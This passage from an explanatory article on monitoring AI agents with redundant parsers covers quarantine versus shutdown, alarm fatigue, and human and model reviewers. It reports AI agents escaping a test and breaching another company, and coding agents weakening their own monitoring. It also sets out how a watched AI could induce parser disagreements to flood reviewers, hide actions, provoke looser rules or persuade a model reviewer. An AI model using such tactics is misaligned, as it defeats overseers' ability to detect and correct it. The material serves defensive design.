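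Stopping at an arbitrary moment can be unsafe for an AI system too. An agent that is moving a database may have deleted the old copy of a table before finishing the new one. The software that runs the agents should therefore define points where a task can safely pause, and the monitor should be able to let a task continue to the next one if the disputed record describes nothing dangerous.

### Turning a compromise into a loss of service

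Computer scientists have designed web servers that halt on any disagreement. In an N-variant system, a design from 2006, several variants of the same program receive the same input, and a monitor compares their behavior. Automated tools produce the variants so that a particular kind of attack cannot succeed against all of them.

In one version, two variants use separate ranges of memory addresses, so no address is valid in both. Ordinary requests do not contain memory addresses, so both variants handle them the same way. An attack that depends on a specific address may take over one variant, but it makes the other try to use an invalid address, which the operating system detects. The monitor then restarts both variants from a state known to be sound.

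The monitor compares the variants whenever they make a request to the operating system, such as to write to a file or send a reply, and it lets nothing out until they match. An attacker who controls one variant therefore cannot use it to change a file or steal data. The attacker can still force another restart by sending the same request again. The designers consider this a success because an attack that could have breached privacy or corrupted data now causes a loss of service at worst.

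In tests, protecting the Apache web server by running two variants with separate addresses increased the delay by 17.6% on a lightly loaded machine and cut throughput by 48% on a fully loaded one. Differences in the timing of threads or signals can also make the variants diverge without an attack.

A monitor with redundant parsers can apply the same principle by blocking each action until the parsers' readings match. But the comparison is limited in two ways. First, the designers of an N-variant system know exactly how the variants differ, so they can argue that every attack of a given kind will cause a divergence. Separately written parsers offer no such guarantee. Second, a web server can restart and drop the request that caused the divergence, since only the sender loses anything, but a monitor that restarted its parsers and moved on to the next record would discard its evidence.

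*Redundancy-Based Intrusion Tolerance Approaches Moving from Classical Fault Tolerance Methods* (Di Giandomenico, Masetti and Chiaradonna, 2022) takes the opposite approach to an attack. Its designs mask the output of a compromised component and keep the service running, while other methods gather enough information to remove the intruder. The adjudicator also has a time limit for each component, so a silent one cannot hold up the rest. Masking makes sense where interruption is the main danger, as in a power grid. For most AI agents, a pause of a few minutes does little harm compared with a wrongly approved payment, which favours halting if the halts are short and affect few tasks.

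### One flight plan stops two systems

On 28 August 2023, a single harmless record stopped the automatic processing of flight plans in the United Kingdom. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) commissioned from a panel, explains what happened.

NATS, the main British air traffic service, uses a system called FPRSA-R to extract the British part of each flight's route and pass it to controllers. A plan arrived that day for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. A European system had already added waypoints, which are named points along the route, to the airline's original plan. FPRSA-R found where the flight would enter British airspace and then looked for where it would leave. It correctly rejected two candidates because they were not in the original plan. The next candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville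 in France. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

The software compared only the codes, so it treated two places on different continents as the same point. The flight therefore appeared to leave the UK long before it entered. To keep corrupt data from reaching the controllers, the software raised a critical error and disconnected itself, as its designers had intended. The backup took over, ran the same software on the same plan and did the same. Both systems had stopped within about 20 seconds.

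The panel found that the flight plan complied fully with the international rules, although Computer Weekly's *Final report on Nats calls for improvements to contingency process* attributes the failure to an incorrectly formatted plan. The specification for FPRSA-R covered duplicate waypoints, but the manufacturer missed that requirement when writing the code.

Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the system handled about 800 in a busy hour, so NATS had to restrict flights. The CAA estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 people. Aviation News Online reports that about 300,000 of them had their flights cancelled and another 95,000 waited more than three hours. The panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

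Failing closed worked in the sense that no corrupt route reached a controller and nobody reported a safety incident resulting from the failure. The disruption came from halting processing for every flight because of a problem with one, and from the time it took to recover.

Recovery was slow partly because the system had no way to set the plan aside. The plan stayed at the front of a queue that would release it only after the system had processed it successfully. Each time engineers reconnected FPRSA-R, the queue sent the plan again and the system stopped again. This went on for about four hours, until the manufacturer's engineers realized someone had to move the plan to another queue. They estimate they found the solution within 30 minutes of NATS contacting them.

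The manufacturer told the panel that it had left out a quarantine so that no plan could get lost. Later messages can amend earlier ones, so a missing plan may corrupt the updates that follow it. NATS added that skipping one plan and continuing was unsafe because the software could not tell whether the fault affected one plan or many. These are reasonable objections to discarding a plan, but they are weaker against quarantine, because the system still has the plan and can hold any later message about the same flight until someone resolves the problem.

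A monitor can also test whether a fault is confined to one record by restarting its parsers and having them read the next hundred records while it holds only the affected task. If the parsers agree on those records, the problem is probably local. If they disagree in many unrelated tasks, the monitor has a reason to stop more of the system.

To avoid repeated crashes, the software that starts the parsers should note each record's number before they read it, and quarantine any record that crashes a parser twice. If a record stops the main monitor, the software should not pass that record to a backup with the same parsers. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that FPRSA-R's design should have prevented this.

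Airport Technology reports that NATS has since added filters to keep similar plans out of FPRSA-R, written an instruction for restarting the system quickly and asked the manufacturer for a permanent software fix.

FPRSA-R had processed more than 15 million flight plans without meeting this combination of waypoints. Most designers would have accepted a total shutdown as a last resort for an event this rare. But a monitor that receives a million records a day processes 15 million in about two weeks, so if it stopped every agent for an equally rare event, it could have about two shutdowns a month.

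### A security monitor that stopped its own computers

The outage of 19 July 2024 began when the company CrowdStrike updated Falcon, a security monitor that watches individual computers for signs of attack. The definition behind the update's rules listed 21 input fields, but the code on each Windows computer supplied only 20 to the component that applied the rules. Earlier rules had accepted any value in the last field, so the component had never needed to read it. A new rule required a specific value there, so the component tried to read the missing field and crashed.

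Part of Falcon runs inside the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed with it. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. As with the flight plan, the same data caused repeated failures. Many computers loaded the faulty file again when they restarted and crashed again, and technicians often had to delete it by hand, one computer at a time.

A mismatch in the number of fields shut down the computer because of where the monitor ran, not because anyone had decided it should. An AI monitor behind a one-way link cannot crash the watched system in this way, but permission that lapses unless renewed deliberately makes the agents depend on the monitor in a similar way. If an update makes every parser fail, no agent will get its permission renewed. Operators can reduce this risk by updating one parser at a time and testing it on stored records first. A parser that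 expects 21 fields will then disagree with the other parsers on the test records, while the agents keep working.

### Spurious and missed trips

Designers of nuclear power plants have long had to decide how readily a safety system should shut down the reactor. A reactor protection system measures quantities such as pressure and temperature through several separate channels, and it shuts down, or "trips", the reactor when enough channels show a dangerous value. Missing a necessary trip could damage the core, but a spurious trip interrupts electricity generation and puts the plant through a sudden change that wears its equipment and requires other safety systems to respond.

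A common arrangement shuts down the reactor when two of four channels signal for it. One broken channel can't cause or prevent a shutdown by itself, and if engineers take a channel out of service for testing, any two of the remaining three can still shut down the reactor. Many plants also hold the control rods up with electric power, so a loss of power lets them fall into the core. Software can apply the same idea by letting permission to act lapse unless it is renewed.

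A monitor's designer can use the same method as plant designers, but not their numbers. Plant designers know what state a trip puts the reactor in, and they have studied how their sensors fail. A disagreement between parsers is also much weaker evidence of danger than two pressure sensors reading above their limit. And unlike a reactor, the monitored AI might be trying to deceive the parsers.

The comparison can start from the benign disagreement rate. Let π be the probability that a disagreement is hostile, L the loss that a stop would prevent if it is, and C the cost of a needless stop. Stopping is worthwhile if:

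`π × L > (1 − π) × C`

In the earlier example with a benign rate of 0.01%, π was about 0.9%, so the loss prevented must be at least 111 times the loss caused by a needless stop. Holding one action for a few seconds easily meets this condition if the action might be a transfer of confidential files. Halting every agent in a company meets it only if the danger is very large.

If each of the 100 or so harmless disagreements a day in that example stopped the whole system for 15 minutes, that would add up to 25 hours of stops a day, and the agents would hardly ever run. If each one instead suspended only a single task for 15 minutes, a system with 900 agents would lose 25 of its 21,600 agent-hours a day, or about 0.1%. So a total shutdown cannot be the ordinary response to a disagreement, even when harmless disagreements are this rare.

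### Matching the stop to the consequence

The right response depends on what the agent would have done if the most harmful reading were true. The monitor should therefore apply its rules to every reading a parser returned, as it would when keeping a dissenting vote. If no parser finished, it has to assume the agent took the worst action its permissions allow. This gives operators another reason to keep those permissions narrow.

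| Most harmful reading | Suitable response |
|---|---|
| The agent reads data it may use, or works in its own temporary folder | Quarantine the record and let the task continue |
| The agent makes a change that operators can undo | Reject the action at a gate, or suspend the task if the monitor only reads a log |
| The agent does something irreversible, such as sending a file outside the company | Hold the action at a gate and suspend the task |
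| The agent alters the monitor, its logs or its own permissions | Suspend the whole system |

The first row deliberately fails open, which is acceptable only because every reading describes something harmless. The last row justifies a total stop because the monitor may no longer be able to trust other records. Evidence that a record has taken control of a parser, or a sudden wave of disagreements across unrelated tasks, justifies a total stop for the same reason. Only a gate can carry out the third row, so operators who want that protection have to put irreversible actions behind one, even if they monitor everything else through the log.

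These responses can also go wrong when an agent deliberately triggers them, so the thresholds need testing against hostile records as well as ordinary ones.

Whatever the monitor does about the activity, it should keep the raw bytes, because each reading contains only one parser's interpretation of them. Once an engineer has fixed the faulty parser and parsed the record again, the new reading may show that a stopped task should resume, or that an action the monitor allowed earlier was a theft.

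The monitor should write each record's bytes to storage before any parser reads them, since a crash could otherwise destroy the record that caused it. The storage should accept new records without allowing changes to old ones, and ordinary programs should not open a disputed record, because bytes that crashed one parser may do more damage in another. If an average record takes up a kilobyte, a million records a day take up about one gigabyte, so a monitor of that size can keep every record for a year. It should do so because records that all the parsers misread in the same way never reach the quarantine.

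## Escalating to humans, and alarm fatigue

A quarantined record stays in dispute until someone examines it. The monitor can escalate it to a human reviewer, who compares the parsers' readings with the raw bytes and then picks a reading, releases a suspended task or reports an attack. People can settle some disputes that no adjudicator can, but they are slow, and their attention drops as false alarms pile up.

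### What a reviewer can add

Suppose one parser reports that an agent wrote to "public" and another reports "payroll". A reviewer can look beyond the single record each parser works on. If the agent's task was to publish a press release, it had little reason to open the payroll folder. A later record may give the new file's full path, and the storage system's log may show which folder changed then. A reviewer who knows the format can also spot a repeated field name or a rounded number within seconds.

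OpenAI has automated part of this comparison. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, one layer of its agent monitoring checks an agent's conversation records against network logs, system telemetry and earlier incidents before deciding whether to alert a person.

Sometimes the specification permits both readings and no other record bears on the event, so nobody can tell which reading is true. The review form should include "cannot be determined" as an option, because a reviewer who has to choose will guess, and the monitor will then store the guess as a fact.

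Reviewers also make mistakes. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 employees of a security operations center, where staff watch an organization's computers for attacks, on real alarms from that center. The employees correctly judged whether an alarm showed a real problem in 83% of cases, but could hardly ever justify their decisions correctly. The sample is small and comes from one center. Still, if a monitor's reviewers were right equally often about hostile and harmless records, they would label 17 of every 100 harmless records hostile. A verdict without a reason also doesn't help the engineer who has to fix the parser, so the review form should ask which bytes made the parsers' readings differ.

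### Displaying a disputed record

A reviewer sees bytes only after a program turns them into characters on a screen, and that program is one more parser the same sender can try to exploit. If the "a" in "pаyroll" is a Cyrillic letter that looks identical to the Latin one, the name refers to a different folder. Unicode also has an invisible character that reverses the text after it. If an agent places it before "txt.exe" in a program's name, the screen shows a name ending in "exe.txt". In a text terminal, control codes can erase earlier output, and a display built as a web page might run a script hidden in a field.

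The safest display interprets as little as possible. It prints each byte as a two-digit hexadecimal number and adds the character beside it only for plain English letters, digits and punctuation. The Latin "payroll" then begins `70 61 79`, and the Cyrillic imitation begins `70 d0 b0 79`. The display must show the parsers' readings the same way, since the sender chose that text too. It should contain no working links and should run on a machine that can't reach the network or grant permissions.

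Next to the bytes, the reviewer needs the competing readings and the place each one came from. Take this record:

`{"action": "write", "folder": "public", "folder": "payroll"}`

| Parser | Folder | Position of the value, counting bytes from 0 | Bytes consumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | public | 31–36 | 60 of 60 |
| B | payroll | 51–57 | 60 of 60 |
| C | rejected: repeated name | 40 (start of the second name) | 47 |

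If the display shows the byte positions where the parsers disagree, the reviewer can find the cause almost at once instead of searching through a record that may be several thousand bytes long. The display could also hide how many parsers gave each reading until the reviewer has chosen one, since people tend to lean on automated recommendations.

### Ninety-six records a day

A reviewer who spends five minutes on each record can handle 96 in eight hours without a break. At a million records a day, a benign disagreement rate of 0.01% produces about 100 disagreements a day, a rate of 1% produces 10,000, and the 7% rate of the permissive PDF parsers produces 70,000.

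| Disagreements a day | Reviewers needed each day | Backlog after 30 days with one reviewer | Time for that reviewer to clear the backlog if no more arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 120 | just over a day |
| 10,000 | 105 | 297,120 | 8.5 years |
| 70,000 | 730 | 2,097,120 | 60 years |

Once a records arrive each day and the reviewers can handle only c, the backlog after t days is:

`(a − c) × t`

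Under this formula the backlog never levels off, so even a slightly understaffed team keeps falling further behind, though more slowly than a badly understaffed one. Faster reviewing reduces the number of reviewers needed, but a team below that number still falls behind without limit. At one minute a record, 10,000 disagreements would still need 21 reviewers.

Queues form even when capacity is sufficient, because records don't arrive evenly. For random arrivals and widely varying review times, a standard formula gives the average wait as s × u/(1 − u), where s is the average review time and u is the share of the reviewer's time spent reviewing. If reviews take five minutes on average, the average wait is 20 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 95 minutes when the reviewer is busy 95% of the time. Splitting 100 daily records between two reviewers keeps each about half busy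 and cuts the average wait to about five minutes while they are on duty.

This formula underestimates the harm from bursts. The 5,000 disagreements that the backup tool caused in one night would take one person 52 days to work through.

Waiting holds up work if each disagreement suspends a task. The average number of suspended tasks equals the rate of disagreements multiplied by the average wait, so with 100 disagreements a day and an average wait of eight hours, about 33 tasks are idle at any time.

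The largest of these loads is realistic for a security team. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million network alerts from one operations center over four years, or about 79,000 a day, for *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* In slides on the same study, Yang (2024) identifies the center as an American supercomputing institute's and lists 227 reports of true attacks from 2002 to 2022. That is about 11 attacks a year, against some 29 million alerts. The ratio is rough, because the two periods differ and one attack can raise many alerts, but a person opening alerts at random could work for years without finding an attack.

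AI companies face similar volumes. After Anthropic's models reached real systems during security tests, the company searched its past transcripts for other cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the search flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, and that Anthropic's own models helped with that review. One person reviewing 96 transcripts a day would have needed about 260 years to finish.

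### When nearly every alarm is false

A team with enough reviewers can still develop alarm fatigue, which means that people respond less to alarms when most are false or there are too many. Hospitals have studied this problem longest.

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues stored every alarm and waveform from the bedside monitors of 461 adults in intensive care. Nurse scientists then classified 12,671 alarms for irregular heartbeats, agreeing with each other 95% of the time, and judged 88.8% of them false. The study did not establish how the nurses on duty responded to the alarms. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reports that dealing with alarms takes up 35% of an intensive-care nurse's working time. According to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical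 Alarm Systems*, nurses ignore alarms or switch them off, and American regulators have attributed deaths to alarm fatigue.

A monitor with a benign rate of 0.01% would give its reviewers an even worse mix, since about 99% of its disagreements would be harmless.

Security analysts describe much the same problem. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centers and interviewed 21 analysts. Practitioners confirmed that their tools raised many false alarms, which they had to check by hand. In the interviews, analysts attributed most alarms to legitimate activity that matched a detection rule. Parser disagreements over harmless records are similar, because in both cases the tool has detected something real that doesn't matter. The study collected opinions from a few dozen people, so the 99% in its title isn't a measured rate.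 Alahmadi and colleagues recommend alarms that analysts can interpret. For a monitor, this means reporting why the parsers disagreed as well as the fact that they did.

Psychologists have tried to find out how accurate a warning aid must be before it helps. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, drawing partly on Wickens and Dixon's 2007 synthesis of the research, puts the threshold at a reliability of about 0.75. Below that, people may keep depending on an aid even though they would do better to ignore it. The paper also expresses the threshold as a sensitivity of 1.35, using a measure that compares the aid's hits with its false alarms:

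`d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)`

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution. An aid that detects 75% of events and gives false alarms on 25% of non-events has a d′ of 0.67 + 0.67, or about 1.35. Parsers that disagree on 90% of hostile records and 0.01% of harmless ones have a d′ of about 5, far above the threshold, but about 99 in 100 of their alarms would still be false. So a designer can't cite the 0.75 threshold as evidence that reviewers will trust the alarms or stay attentive to them.

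### Alarm limits in control rooms

Industrial plants limit how many alarms an operator receives. The best-known guide is Publication 191, *Alarm Systems* (fourth edition, 2024), from EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment. ABB, which makes control systems, summarizes the guide's benchmarks as less than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. *Alarm management by numbers*, an article from Emerson, another manufacturer, lists typical targets of under 288 alarms a day for each operator, with action required above 432. The chemical engineers' institution IChemE, citing EEMUA and the American standard ISA-18.2, defines an alarm flood as more alarms than the operator can manage, for example over ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

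Emerson's 288 alarms a day come to 12 an hour, the pace of a reviewer who spends five minutes on each record and takes no breaks. At EEMUA's stricter figure, a reviewer would receive at most 48 records in an eight-hour shift and spend four hours reviewing them. At that pace, one desk staffed around the clock could handle 144 disagreements a day. That is enough for 100 a day, but 10,000 would require 70 desks. The comparison is loose because a plant operator must also run the plant, whereas a reviewer has only the records to handle.

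Staying under a daily limit doesn't prevent fatigue. Explosions at an Australian gas plant in September 1998 killed two people and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing on human factors in the oil and gas industry, reports that investigators found operators routinely ignored alarms, which arrived at 300 to 400 a day. That rate is above Emerson's target but below its action limit. *Clinical Alarms in intensive care* (Bridi, Louro and da Silva, 2014), a study of alarm fatigue in a coronary unit, recorded 10.6 alarms an hour, which is below Emerson's hourly target. A monitor's operators should therefore track both the number of disagreements and the share that lead to any action.

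### How people treat requests from AI agents

More recent evidence comes from coding agents, many of which ask for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of its permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

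Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

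Anthropic used these figures to defend a product decision, and the testers weren't protecting their own files. The fall from 17% to 5% may also be partly because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest. A trained reviewer who spends five minutes on each record should do better than 13.6%. But unlike the hospital counts, the experiment tested detection directly, and the dangerous text was in plain view.

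People also remove checks that bother them. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after about 750 sessions. Growing trust may explain part of that rise. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented. They may have rejected many for reasons of taste, but this is some evidence that people examine a request more closely when it comes rarely and gives them something they can judge.

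A person who reads an alarm may still misjudge it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. This was one of several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

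Escalation is also slow compared with how fast an agent acts. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's high-priority alerts now typically reach staff within 15 minutes, which is long enough for an agent to run hundreds of commands. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that responds to attempts to escape a test environment by blocking the action and ending the task before alerting a human. A slow review then delays the work, but the action doesn't run in the meantime.

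### Grouping by cause and ranking by consequence

One quirk can cause thousands of disagreements, so reviewers can examine causes instead of individual records. A program groups records from the same tool in which the same parsers disagree in the same way about the same field. If 10,000 disagreements have 20 causes, a reviewer who checks three examples of each cause, at five minutes per example, needs five hours. Snelgar, in an engineering dissertation on one industrial site, examined the worst alarms of a six-month period and identified changes that could cut the alarm rate by an estimated 40%. Fixing a cause prevents its alarms from returning.

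One hostile record can hide among thousands of harmless ones with the same pattern. If reviewers have dismissed every case where one parser rounds a long number, they will also dismiss the case where that number identifies an account the agent may not touch. A dismissal should therefore cover only records that are harmless under every parser's reading. It also needs an expiry date, because the software behind it will change. Kersten (2023) describes how security teams' written procedures for known alerts are poorly maintained and, in extreme cases, reduce first-line analysts to following a fixed algorithm.

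The monitor should rank disagreements by how harmful the most harmful reading would be, as it does when deciding whether to stop a task. A disagreement about the target folder or the action would go to the top of the queue, and one about the format of a date would go to the bottom.

Priorities tend to inflate, though. EEMUA's benchmark gives high priority to only 5% of alarms, but Guy (2016), who compared alarms at two companies with industry standards, found high priority five to six times as often as the standard allows. Even keeping to 5% may not be enough. With 10,000 disagreements, 500 would be high priority, which is too many for a team of five to review in a day, and nobody would ever reach the rest.

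### Samples and planted tests

Reviewers can check a random sample of the records that they would otherwise never reach. OpenAI does this with agent activity that its first filter passes, sending a random 5% on for further automated review. Sampling is a good way to find out whether the ranking is wrong, because it needs no assumption about which records matter. It is a poor way to catch a single attack, since a 5% sample misses any one hostile record 95% of the time. If an agent sends k hostile records, the chance that the sample includes at least one is:

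`1 − 0.95ᵏ`

This passes 50% at 14 records and 95% at 59. By then an agent that needed only one has long since succeeded.

Operators can plant hostile records to learn whether reviewers would recognize them, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. Planted records also make real threats seem less rare, which may help reviewers stay alert. But they use up reviewing time, and a small number gives an imprecise result. A reviewer who catches nine out of ten may have a true detection rate anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%. Reviewers may also learn to recognize planted records by their style, and the result applies only to the kinds of attack the testers thought of. Operators have to keep a separate list of planted records so that nobody stops or accuses an agent because of one.

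### A language model as first reviewer

A language model can read all 10,000 disagreements in a day and pass on to people only those it can't explain. AI companies already screen agents' conduct this way. At Anthropic, automated review leaves about 50 transcripts a week, which go to researchers in AI control, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own report. The commentary adds that the monitoring doesn't cover all use of agents.

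In Claude Code, a fast model first decides whether to block a command, with instructions to err toward blocking. If it would block, a slower step reasons through the case. Anthropic measured both error rates:

| Stage | Harmless commands blocked (10,000 real ones) | Overeager actions missed (52 real ones) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic ones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
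| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An agent's action is overeager when it tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. The slower step cut false alarms by a factor of about 21 but let through more dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, of which the system missed about nine, so the true rate could be half that or nearly twice as high.

If a model screened parser disagreements equally well, it would pass on about 40 of 10,000 harmless ones a day, which one reviewer could handle, or 280 of 70,000, which would take three reviewers. It would also dismiss perhaps one hostile record in six. These figures come from judging conduct rather than parser disagreements, so they show only the size of the trade-off. Adding a tired reviewer behind the model wouldn't catch many of the hostile records it dismissed. In the planted-command experiment, people caught only six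 commands that the classifier had allowed, while 110 got past both the people and the classifier.

A model, unlike a comparator, responds to what the record means, so the sender can try to persuade it. An agent could name a file "known date-format issue, close this alert", and the model would read that name as part of the evidence. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and tool outputs from a transcript before the classifier sees it, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. A monitor can't remove all such material, because the model has to review the disputed bytes.

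The designer can still restrict what the model receives. A program could describe the disagreement without including any of the sender's text. For example, it could report that parsers A and B disagree about the folder, that the values have 6 and 7 characters, and that the second value repeats a field name. That is enough to recognize most known causes. If the model needs the bytes, it can get them in hexadecimal, although a capable model may still decode the message. The model should have no tools that reach outside its own environment, and it should answer by choosing from a fixed list.

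Deliberate attacks can still succeed after a monitor has been repaired. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions and reported the successful ones to Anthropic. Anthropic says it then strengthened the classifier, and the miss rate on these attacks and a hidden set fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were harsher than ordinary traffic, but a monitor has to be designed for such attacks.

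A model reviewer also reads text in chunks of several characters, so it may overlook an invisible character or miscount a row of digits in a record. It can avoid some of these errors by running a small program on the bytes. OpenAI's investigating agent already writes and runs code in an isolated environment to examine evidence. But if the reviewer belongs to the same model family as the watched agent, the agent may be able to predict which explanations the reviewer will accept.

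People therefore need to check a random sample of what the model dismisses. If they examine 300 dismissed records and find none hostile, they can be 95% confident that the hostile share is below 1%. Among 10,000 disagreements a day, almost 100 could still be hostile.

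## Disagreements caused on purpose by the watched AI

The sender of a record can deliberately cause the parsers to disagree, and measuring the benign disagreement rate doesn't prepare reviewers for these induced disagreements. Once a sender has found one record that the parsers disagree on, it can usually produce more.

An AI system could cause parser disagreements without planning to. Suppose training rewards an agent for finishing tasks, and the agent finishes more of them when the parsers disagree about its records and the records go unchecked. Training could then strengthen whatever habit produces those records.

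### Four aims

An AI system could gain from a disagreement in at least four ways, depending on how the monitor responds:

| Aim | Response it exploits | What the sender gains |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaust the reviewers | Escalating to a human | An important record waits in the queue or gets only a glance |
| Have records discarded | Discarding the record | The monitor loses its trace of an action |
| Force shutdowns until the operators loosen the rule | Failing closed | The operators raise the threshold or switch off the check |
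| Learn about the monitor | Any reaction the sender can observe | The sender finds out which records cause a reaction |

Discarding disputed records is the easiest response for the watched AI to exploit, because it can hide an action by making the parsers disagree on a single record. Quarantine removes most of this advantage by keeping the record's bytes. The other three aims usually require many disputed records.

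An agent that forces shutdowns by causing parser disagreements gains only if people respond by loosening the shutdown rule. Suppose a monitor suspends all 900 agents whenever its parsers disagree, and one agent causes a disagreement every afternoon. Each time, engineers lose an hour of work and find a harmless record. A manager who loosened the rule after two weeks would be acting reasonably on the evidence, and the agent would have succeeded. Operators can guard against this by deciding in advance who may loosen the rule, and by requiring an explanation of the recent disagreements before anyone does.

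A majority vote resists the first three aims whenever most of the parsers agree, since nobody has to review, discard or stop anything. But it gives the sender a reason to look for records that most of the parsers misread.

As of late October 2026, no public report appears to describe an AI system flooding its monitor with disputed records or deliberately making the monitor's parsers disagree. In the nearest case, two OpenAI coding agents directly weakened their own monitoring during ordinary engineering work, which OpenAI disclosed on 20 October, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). The company can't yet explain why, and Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that it is still assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring.

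The lack of reports of a watched AI causing parser disagreements on purpose is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. If operators file each disagreement as a parser bug, they won't ask whether the AI meant to cause it.

### False alarms as an attack

Attackers have used false alarms against other kinds of monitor for at least 25 years. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001), in *An Achilles’ Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, studied Snort, a program that compares network traffic with patterns from known attacks. They built a tool that could set off almost every one of Snort's alarms without carrying out the attacks. They describe several uses for such a tool:

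- An attacker can hide a real attack among the false alarms.
- By forging the source address, the attacker can make someone else look responsible.
- Enough false alarms discredit everything in the detector's log as evidence.
- The attacker can repeat a harmless activity until administrators learn to ignore it, and then use the same activity in an attack.
- If the detector learns what normal traffic looks like, the attacker can feed it misleading examples.

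If the watched AI causes parser disagreements during the trial period, the designer will count them as harmless, overestimate the rate of benign disagreements, and set the alarm threshold too high. The designer can reduce this risk by comparing the trial results with records that people or a different AI model produced while doing the same tasks.

A separate tool called Stick could set off 450 alarms in two seconds. At five minutes each, one reviewer would need 37.5 hours to check them. Patton and colleagues worried more about a few well-chosen false alarms, because a competent administrator would recognize a flood like Stick's.

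Their main remedy was to have the detector check context. A forged packet often doesn't belong to any real connection, so a detector that tracks connections can dismiss it. A monitor can likewise compare a disputed record with the storage system's log. This helps less against an agent, which can carry out a real but harmless action and write a record of it that the parsers read differently. Checking the context would then confirm that the action took place.

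Attackers also flood human reviewers. The Hacker News' *Attackers Don't Just Send Phishing Emails. They Weaponize Your SOC's Workload* (2026) describes campaigns that send thousands of crude fraudulent emails and a few carefully targeted ones. As reports pile up, analysts spend less time on each and judge messages by superficial resemblance to earlier harmless ones. An investigation that should take five minutes can take up to 12 hours.

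### Safeguards that block the wrong people

Since 2024, researchers have found similar weaknesses in the language models that screen requests to AI systems. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, generated innocent-looking strings of about 30 characters that made the safeguard Llama Guard 3 reject over 97% of harmless requests. In their scenario, the attacker knows the safeguard's internal parameters and plants the string in a template that the victim's software adds to every request, so the victim appears to be sending forbidden content. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) lists this method as one of three prominent denial-of-service attacks, which make a service unavailable to its users.

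Images can have the same effect. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, altered harmless pictures so slightly that people wouldn't notice, and safeguards rejected them in 78% to 84% of attempts. They warn that frustrated users might disable the safeguard. Operators could similarly respond to forced shutdowns by loosening a monitor's rule.

An attacker can also slow a safeguard down instead of causing a false alarm. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, placed text in web pages that made a safeguard reason for much longer than usual before approving an agent's next action. They tested this on ten shopping tasks:

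| Condition | Tasks completed | Average time per step | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 1.3 seconds | 0 |
| Attack, no 30-second limit | 4 of 10 | 35.3 seconds | 5 |
| Attack, action allowed after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 22.3 seconds | 17 |
| Attack, action blocked after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 57.5 seconds | 34 |

A difference of one or two completions means little across only ten tasks. The timeout results matter more. An agent entered payment details and submitted a purchase without review when a timeout allowed the action. When a timeout blocked the action, the safeguard stopped 34 of 55 actions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that an attacker can exploit any fixed timeout policy.

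This conclusion applies more to a model that reviews disagreements than to the parsers. A language model's reasoning time varies greatly, while a designer can limit the size and nesting of records so that a parser always finishes quickly.

The researchers also tested agents that shared one safeguard. A single planted document occupied it for over 12 minutes, and agents that had never read the document waited about two minutes for their own checks. A monitor can limit such delays by keeping a separate queue for each source and taking one disputed record from each in turn. An agent that sends 10,000 disputed records then mostly delays the review of its own records.

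### Two Bitcoin transactions

The clearest precedent for deliberately making parsers disagree comes from the Bitcoin blockchain. Its users, like Ethereum's, run several independently written programs. Most use Bitcoin Core, and some use an alternative called btcd. LND, a program for making fast payments outside the blockchain, used btcd's code to read each new block of transactions.

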